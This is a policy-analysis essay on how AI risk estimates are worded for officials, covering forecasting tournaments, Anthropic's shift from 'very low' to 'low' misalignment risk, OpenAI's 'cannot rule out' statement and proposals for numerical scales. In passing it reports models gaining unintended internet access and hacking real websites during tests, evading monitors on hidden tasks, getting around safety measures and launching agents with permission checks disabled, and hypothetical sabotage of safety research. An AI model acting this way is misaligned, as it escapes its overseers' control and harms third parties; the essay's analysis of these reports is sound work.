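Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would have been about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they were not independent. One mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four errors, so the table is closer to evidence of one large error than of four.

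Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple forecast of no change. That forecast did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that didn't happen. This is the same weakness in scoring that makes a forecast of 0% look good.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risk were all close to zero. A minister therefore can't use the short-term record to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

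The record is more useful for judging the two parts of a conditional forecast. Forecasters expected AI to match virologists after 2030, but it did so by 2025. They also expected LLMs to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but the trial found no improvement. They underestimated how fast AI would advance and assumed too readily that capability would translate into harm. These errors bias an estimate of the final risk in opposite directions, so correcting only the first, by moving each capability's date earlier and keeping the conditional probabilities, could easily produce an estimate that is too high.

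Such links are easier to test with harms that happen every year. The 2026 panel also forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Within a few years, policymakers will be able to check whether the FBI's figures are following either path, although fraud can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

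## How AI developers and official reports word small risks

Forecasters in surveys and tournaments have to give a number. The companies that build the most capable AI systems usually describe the risk in words, although they know far more about their own models than any forecaster does. An official who wants to know how dangerous a new model is will probably start with what its developer wrote.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes two kinds of document on the risks of its models. A system card accompanies each new model and describes what it can do and how the company restricts it. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's models together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the risk reports valuable for transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

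### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment will contribute to a catastrophe. Misalignment roughly means that a model's own reasoning leads it to act unethically, illegally or against its developer's intentions. Anthropic (2025) first rated this risk in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and its *Risk Report* (2026) used almost the same words in February. In April, Anthropic published an update for Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It later rated Claude Sonnet 5 (*System Card*, 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

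| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | All, mainly Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" |
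| August 2026 | All | "low" |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's risk label did not track the size of the gains in model ability, which drive the risk. In April, Anthropic told readers that the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined. Anthropic changed the label in August, when the most capable model in the report, an internal one called Model 2, was only somewhat better than its predecessor.

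The August change came from new evidence; the models had been just as dangerous in July. Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and says its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. According to thezvi, models in these tests had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI, a rival developer, prompted it to review old records.

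A stricter system would have kept the risk and the uncertainty apart, as the IPCC tries to do with likelihood and confidence. But losing confidence in an argument can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the company's safety arguments are right and 5% if they are wrong. If the company is 95% sure of its arguments, the overall chance is about 0.35%. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 1.1%, roughly three times as high. Those three inputs would be more useful to officials than the word "low", because they show that the danger depends mostly on whether the arguments are right.

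Readers can't tell how much the risk rose, because a change from "very low" to "low" could mean from 0.01% to 1%, or from 1% to 1.2%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) told its readers that the risks were still low, but not as low as last time, and they could conclude little more than that. Readers who rely on the everyday meaning of "low" may draw the wrong conclusion. In the experiments on wording, people took "the likelihood is low" to mean a chance of 18% on average, which is presumably not what Anthropic means.

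Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different labels but has not always used them consistently. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. Seven weeks later, the same one-word difference made the news. But in February, Anthropic had rated three of its four main risks "very low" in a table and then written just below it that all four were "low".

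Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low", where Anthropic had written "very low". Without a shared scale, readers can't tell whether METR was endorsing Anthropic's rating or putting the risk one step higher.

### What the rating measures

"Low" also describes something more complicated than a probability. thezvi's account of the August report explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It divides this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Each part is the product of three quantities:

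chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This formula is sensible, but Anthropic fills it in with words instead of numbers. For example, it considers unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose the misalignment would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the overall chance is 0.02%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 0.45%, more than twenty times as high. Both readings of "very unlikely" fit the IPCC's scale.

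The harm can be indirect. In February Anthropic was concerned that sabotage, such as a model secretly altering the results of safety research, might make a later catastrophe more likely. Its example of a serious enough effect was "a 50%+ proportional increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, with no starting probability. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, a 50% increase raises it to 3%, so a 1% chance of such sabotage adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall chance. "Very low" could refer to the 1%, to the 0.01 points or to a mixture of the two.

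Anthropic states more clearly what the risk depends on, which is how capable the models are and how people use them. It says sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior engineers with little oversight. Officials can at least use these verbal conditional forecasts to see which way the risk is moving, though "highly plausible" is on neither the IPCC's scale nor the American one.

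The rating has no end date either, whereas the UK's risk register gives a set period for each risk. The August report covers models that existed on 15 July, including the ways they might corrupt their successors, but thezvi wishes it had also projected the risk from future models. An official writing a law that will take effect in two years needs that projection more than the current rating.

Finally, a rating for one company may not describe the danger from the whole industry. In its February report, Anthropic distinguished between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. Governments need to know the second risk and how far other developers' practices fall short.

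### Exact scores and vague risks

Anthropic measures capability, which drives the risk, in detail. In its September card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its index of general capability (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00), compared with 159.46 for Mythos 5. On a virology test developed partly by SecureBio, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The card's summary includes no comparable figure with its ratings of risk.

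Some of the scores show how close a model is to a dangerous level. One test measures whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, thezvi reports. Even without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, an official can track these scores across reports and ask what the company will do when a model reaches 85%.

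A higher score doesn't always mean a higher risk, because safeguards change too. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. With its visible reasoning switched off, it succeeded 22% of the time. But Anthropic had also replaced its monitor with a stronger model. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at escaping oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was new, so it left the rating at "low". That conclusion depends on what counts as significant, because Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time against the older monitor.

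Even a precise frequency can mislead by making a risk sound negligible. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 got around safety measures, or started other agents with their permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). That limit would allow almost 10,000 cases in 100 million completions. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm a case could do. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish its user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own, which is more reassuring than the percentage.

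### The ratings that got less attention

News coverage of the August report concentrated on misalignment, but a comparison of the February table with the September card shows that two other ratings had moved as well:

| Risk | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, but still not negligible |
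| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Model below the danger threshold, "with some uncertainty" |

Someone who reads only the September card could easily miss this. Anthropic writes there that it "continue[s]" to assess the risk from automated research as low, which is true of the period since August but not since February. It also says it is less confident in this rating than before, because its models now get top marks on its most concrete tests and it sees early signs that AI is speeding up its research.

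The February rating for automated research was already in dispute. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR was criticising the argument for the claim, which could still be true. But when a reviewer with access to confidential material finds a company's case for a "very low" rating inadequate, an official has good reason to plan for a higher risk than the label suggests.

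The rating for known weapons relied partly on classifiers, programs that block a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the August document disclosed an eleven-month gap in this protection, from May 2025 to April 2026, and calls it the most serious thing in the document. The gap was open when Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February. Anthropic's contractors are less likely than strangers to want a weapon, so the gap may not have added much danger. Even so, an official comparing "very low" in February with "low" in September should not assume that the danger rose, because some of it was already present in February.

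Officials can't check most of this themselves. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public versions of its reports, including many of its indicators of how much AI is speeding up its research. Its policy allows outside reviewers, but thezvi notes that the trust that can request a review of the August report had not done so.

### "Cannot rule out" at OpenAI

OpenAI describes some of its risks as levels of capability. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level.

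"Cannot rule out" would have been correct at a probability of 2% or 90%, so nobody can say how large the change was. In the IPCC's sea-level projections the phrase refers to a future event, but OpenAI was uncertain about a model that already existed, and it resolved the question in 25 days. An official can learn from the second statement that a danger is present, but not how likely anybody is to use Astra to cause a disaster, which also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

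Anthropic handles the same kind of uncertainty by assuming the worse case. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so it applies the protections for a model that could. This seems more useful to policymakers because it tells them what the company is doing as well as what it doesn't know. If developers recorded how often "cannot rule out" later became "reached", officials could eventually attach a rough probability to the phrase.

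### Legal duties and numerical limits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines "catastrophic risk" more specifically than Anthropic does. The legal definition covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In its February report, Anthropic said it used the term in its "plain meaning", giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and addressed the legal definitions in separate documents. An event that kills 60 people would meet the legal threshold but fall far short of the plain meaning. Smaller disasters are usually more likely, so a legislator who reads that catastrophic risk is "low" should not assume that the risk is also low under the legal definition.

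SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the summaries don't have to include probabilities. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks without saying how probable a risk must be to count as material. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it accepts qualitative estimates, so a company can comply by writing "unlikely". Anthropic covers both sets of rules in a single compliance framework.

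Anthropic is no more exact in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), where it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If a model raised the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 0.4%, as in the experts' forecasts with safeguards, regulators could disagree about whether the change was significant, because it is an increase of a third but only 0.1 percentage points.

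A government could replace such phrases with a numerical limit, for example by prohibiting any model that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Legislators would then decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice that developers now make. In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion without at least a rough probability to weigh against the benefits.

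The main objection is that nobody can measure whether a model adds 0.09 or 0.11 points. A developer whose product depended on the answer would have a strong incentive to arrive at 0.09, and centuries could pass before events proved it wrong. Similarly, Anthropic says it avoids detailed limits because it can't yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. It admits that a drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

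Limits on capability are easier to check, but companies that write their own limits can also change them. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a limit in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the limit or find a way around it. He considers this a mistake even when the developer is right about the model, because a commitment is worth little if the company reconsiders it whenever it becomes inconvenient. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the limit.

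A government could avoid some of these problems by basing its rules on capability tests and requiring developers to publish the range of probabilities behind each rating. For example, a developer might write "Low, by which we mean between 0.1% and 2% over the next five years". That range would be too uncertain to enforce as a limit, but METR could say whether it agreed, and if the next report gave "between 0.5% and 5%", an official would know roughly how much the estimate had changed.

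## Whether the climate methods work for AI

A developer seems to tell officials more by defining "low" as "between 0.1% and 2%" than by writing only "low". But some researchers think such numbers do more harm than good, because nobody has a sound way to produce them.

### Whether to give policymakers a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start their argument with legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons. An official who restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to everyone who loses by the decision.

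For human extinction, they argue, no forecaster can supply that explanation. Car insurers can count past accidents, and their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which accidents they count, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and the politics around it, so they have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

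Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can't tell from past accuracy which forecasters to believe. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

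This is too pessimistic. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the logarithmic rule needs only about 100,000 questions, and if every question also concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, it needs roughly 1,000. A large tournament on rare events could include that many, though skill at those questions might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasters often belong to circles that worry about extinction. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of her range. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) adds that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Other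 scoring rules, however, barely penalize forecasters who ignore rare disasters.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that the critics have their own probabilities but don't state them. They recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will interpret "negligible" in different ways. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and acknowledges that this gives her an interest in the answer.

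In Hickman's main example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. A cyberattack using AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, now puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand. The second person, who had expected the attack, moves only to 10.2%. Hickman uses these changes to show where the two people disagree.

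The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. If she sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her estimate today should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she said. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had said "negligible".

Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. They stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. In late January, President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". The numbers were easier to follow than the phrase, but this is a single success chosen in hindsight, and the probability was never small.

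Another reply, in Lawfare, argued that governments can regulate uncertain risks and that experts' estimates, though rough, have some basis. A reader of the original essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it.

Decisions imply probabilities even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a regulation would cost $2 billion a year and prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, a government that rejects the regulation is acting as if the yearly chance of the disaster were below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the need for a probability when a policy would be worth having anyway, but such policies may be far too weak if the risk is high.

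Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike these numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* discusses an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction. He would rather ask people what minimum policy would prevent it. One participant liked this question but found it harder to answer, and said most people probably already have an implicit probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that an unexplained estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, such as 3%, is a poor reason to ban anything. Their argument is weaker for smaller disasters that resemble past ones. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgment and rates for comparable events to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It concludes that this chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped a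 further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and to plan attacks. The report equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Critics can dispute each step of this estimate, which they cannot do when given only a figure.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the numbers but give officials more than one. (People in the field call their personal probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)".)

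Lohn imagines a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. One face out of six is known to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. Up to four faces could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, or 67%. A person who is asked for the probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance, and it disappears once somebody has seen every face.

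Suppose an adviser weighs the evidence about an AI disaster and assigns 0.02 to it happening, 0.58 to it not happening and 0.40 to "undecided". Belief is then 2%, and plausibility, which adds the undecided part, is 42%. Lohn's formula for a single probability leaves out the undecided part and gives 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.58), or 3.3%. Splitting the undecided part equally between the two outcomes would give 22%. A minister who received only the 3.3% figure would not know how much it depended on the way the undecided part was handled.

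The two numbers can also show why an estimate has changed. If new evidence moves 0.02 from "undecided" to "happening", belief doubles to 4% and plausibility stays at 42%. If a safety argument turns out to be weak and 0.10 moves from "not happening" to "undecided", belief stays at 2% but plausibility rises to 52%. Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" mostly because the case for safety had weakened, but readers could not tell that from the label.

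Lohn shows that two groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, and still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, because the group giving 0.1% has much more evidence against it. He doubts that this explains the actual dispute between the sceptical and concerned forecasters, since they also seemed to disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle whether it does.

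The method is harder to use when an adviser has to combine the judgments of several experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both say they don't know about the rest, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to safety, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

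High plausibility can also come from ignorance alone. If nobody has studied a danger, its belief is 0% and its plausibility is 100%. Lohn expects large plausibility figures to motivate stronger policy, but that would reward people for inventing unexamined dangers. An official could also easily mistake "42% plausible" for a 42% chance, and Lohn does not report testing these figures on anybody. The safest part of his proposal is to have officials ask, alongside the probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

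### Scenarios with a loss attached

Lohn's method assumes that everyone knows which disaster they are discussing. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst AI disasters may be ones that nobody has imagined. They warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

One proposal for AI is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. An agency would write a similarly detailed AI scenario, and underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and the losses it would cause. The agency would publish the scenario with the estimates, add them to its total for known risks, and start on another.

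If the underwriters give one story a 0.2% yearly chance and a loss of $500 billion, it adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. Without the exercise, an analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of that story would miss $0.7 billion of this on average. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears, since somebody has to put a probability on each story.

They admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the estimates. They deal with this by assuming that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which is doubtful if people tend to overestimate rare events. Participants in the Atlanta exercise mainly estimated losses, so it is no evidence that insurers can estimate the probability of something unprecedented. A detailed scenario is also much less likely than the general danger it illustrates. A minister who reads that one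 attack on one city has a 0.001% chance still needs the total probability of all such attacks.

### Likelihood terms and confidence ratings

A shared likelihood scale would be easy to adopt for AI and would help readers compare risk estimates. At present, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's "very low" and METR's "low" refer to the same level of risk. The IPCC's scale would show the change in the epidemic forecasts, because 0.3% is "exceptionally unlikely" and 1.5% is "extremely unlikely". But it fails for rarer outcomes, because every probability below 1% is "exceptionally unlikely". In 2022, AI experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were in that category.

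An AI scale would therefore need several steps below 1%, perhaps one for each factor of ten, to keep the information that coarse scales lose, as Friedman and colleagues found. Even on that scale, the middle half of the answers in the later outbreak survey would span three or four steps. A report that gave only one step would hide this disagreement, so it should also give the range.

The IPCC's separate confidence rating is probably more useful for AI than for climate, because the evidence about AI is weaker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research on AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative, and argued that researchers need both a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a reliable way to test it. More trials have appeared since then, but inferring the risk of an epidemic from laboratory tests still depends on judgment.

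Governments should not copy the IPCC's rules exactly, though. Under the 2010 guidance, authors who have limited evidence and little agreement report only those two facts. For AI, that rule would remove nearly every probability and leave ministers with the kind of sentence that annoyed Socolow. Governments would do better to publish a range, label it "low confidence" and answer Lohn's two questions beside it.

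### Plotting risk against AI capability

Climate scientists can plot risk against warming because everyone agrees what temperature is and how to measure it. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with climate for this reason, noting that climate researchers have measurable outcomes and established models. The contrast is weaker for ice sheets, whose collapse the models can't predict reliably, but even there researchers can plot the risk against a warming level they know how to measure.

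AI has many measures of capability but no agreed equivalent of temperature in climate science. A model can improve at mathematics without improving at laboratory work, and a single index would hide the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exam scores don't predict whether AI will replace workers. The novices' trial supports their caution, since models that had matched virologists on a written test did not measurably help beginners in a laboratory.

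A table of conditions is therefore more suitable than a curve. Williams and colleagues asked about thirteen levels or kinds of capability, and readers can check each one separately. The later survey's estimates for different success rates among novices are the most similar to the IPCC's heatwave chart. But the outbreak figures are opinions, while the heatwave figures come from climate models that scientists can compare with past weather.

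AI also changes too fast for assessments several years apart, like the IPCC's. In the study by Williams and colleagues, AI matched the virologists years before the median respondent expected. An AI table would need an update whenever a model met one of the table's conditions. It should also mark the conditions AI has already met, so that ministers don't mistake them for warnings about the future.

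The effects of policy are also harder to estimate for AI than for climate. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil essay, Malcolm Sharpe pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no clear "no safety work" baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary business. Sharpe concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

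A minister who can compare two specific policies doesn't need to know what the risk would be in a world without any safety work. The epidemic forecasts compared the risk with and without certain safeguards. The IPCC similarly shows separate projections for different emissions scenarios without saying which one governments will choose.

### Storylines and independent assessors

Storylines transfer fairly well to AI because they don't need a probability. They can also identify early signs of danger, which Hickman considers a large part of forecasting's value to policymakers. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. An official could then see, for example, that an attacker's plan would fail if a company screened his order of synthetic DNA.

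Physics limits what a climate storyline can contain, so a writer can't have the Greenland ice sheet melt in a week. AI storylines are much less constrained, and a vivid one can make readers pay less attention to its probability. An agency should therefore publish each storyline with a probability range, a confidence rating and an estimate of the loss. It should also have one group write the storylines and another estimate their probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

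A panel of independent assessors is harder to copy for AI, because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, whereas climate scientists can publish their measurements for rivals to check. Developers also profit from selling those models, which gives them reason to play down a danger and perhaps also to advertise how powerful the models are. Independent forecasters can be biased too, since many of the tournament's experts came from groups already worried about AI.

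Governments could reduce these problems by giving a panel legal access to confidential test results and including known sceptics among its members. An outside moderator could collect anonymous estimates, as Zommers and colleagues proposed for the IPCC, and publish all of them with the median. The panel would also have to work faster than the IPCC, and its members could agree in advance which test results would trigger a new estimate. A minister would then know that AI companies hadn't chosen the number, although these steps wouldn't make the forecasts accurate.

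### A statement for a minister

An adviser could use the epidemic forecasts to write the following:

> There is a small chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. In a 2025 survey of 46 experts, the median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AI has since met that condition, but a later group of forecasters still gave 0.3%, so we do not know how much the danger has grown. We have low confidence in all these figures, because they rest on judgment and experts disagree widely. The experts put the chance at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, or 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA. Our next estimate could be higher or lower.

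The table gives the reason for each phrase and the main weakness in the evidence for it.

| Phrase | Reason for using it | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| "a small chance" | Similar positive phrases direct attention to the outcome, while "unlikely" directs it away | At a 1% risk, positive wording did not improve decisions in the landslide game |
| "in 2028", "more than 100,000 people" | Readers misjudge a probability without a period and a definition | Two experts who agree on the chance could still expect very different death tolls |
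| "0.3%", "1.5%" | Absolute probabilities in one format let readers see both the level and the rise | No official in the studies had to act on a stated probability below 5% |
| "on the assumption that AI could match" | Links the risk to something that people can check | A written test may be a poor guide to what novices can do |
| "a later group of forecasters still gave 0.3%" | Stops the minister from treating 1.5% as today's risk | The later group was different and used a broader definition of an outbreak |
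| "low confidence" | Keeps the quality of the evidence apart from the size of the risk | Officials may respond to deep uncertainty by doing nothing |
| "1.25%, or 0.4%" | Shows what a policy might achieve | The experts imagined the safeguards working, and nobody has tested them against a real attacker |
| "higher or lower" | Counters the habit of expecting another rise | Nobody has tested whether this sentence works |

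The statement leaves out "fivefold" because a ratio tends to make a small change seem larger. It also leaves out "cannot be ruled out", which would be true at almost any probability. It omits the chance of human extinction because the evidence for that is much weaker. The later group lowered its median to 0.2% after the laboratory trial. An adviser with room for another sentence should add this estimate, because it is the most recent and is lower than the group's previous one.

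The minister may still not know whether a cut from 1.25% to 0.4% is worth paying for. GovAI valued an increase of the same size, 0.85 percentage points, at roughly $100 billion a year. That figure is based on an average epidemic killing about 1.4 million people. If the average were 150,000, the same cut would be worth about $11 billion a year. Even the lower sum could justify fairly expensive safeguards, but only if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. The trial with mid-2025 models provided no evidence that it had.
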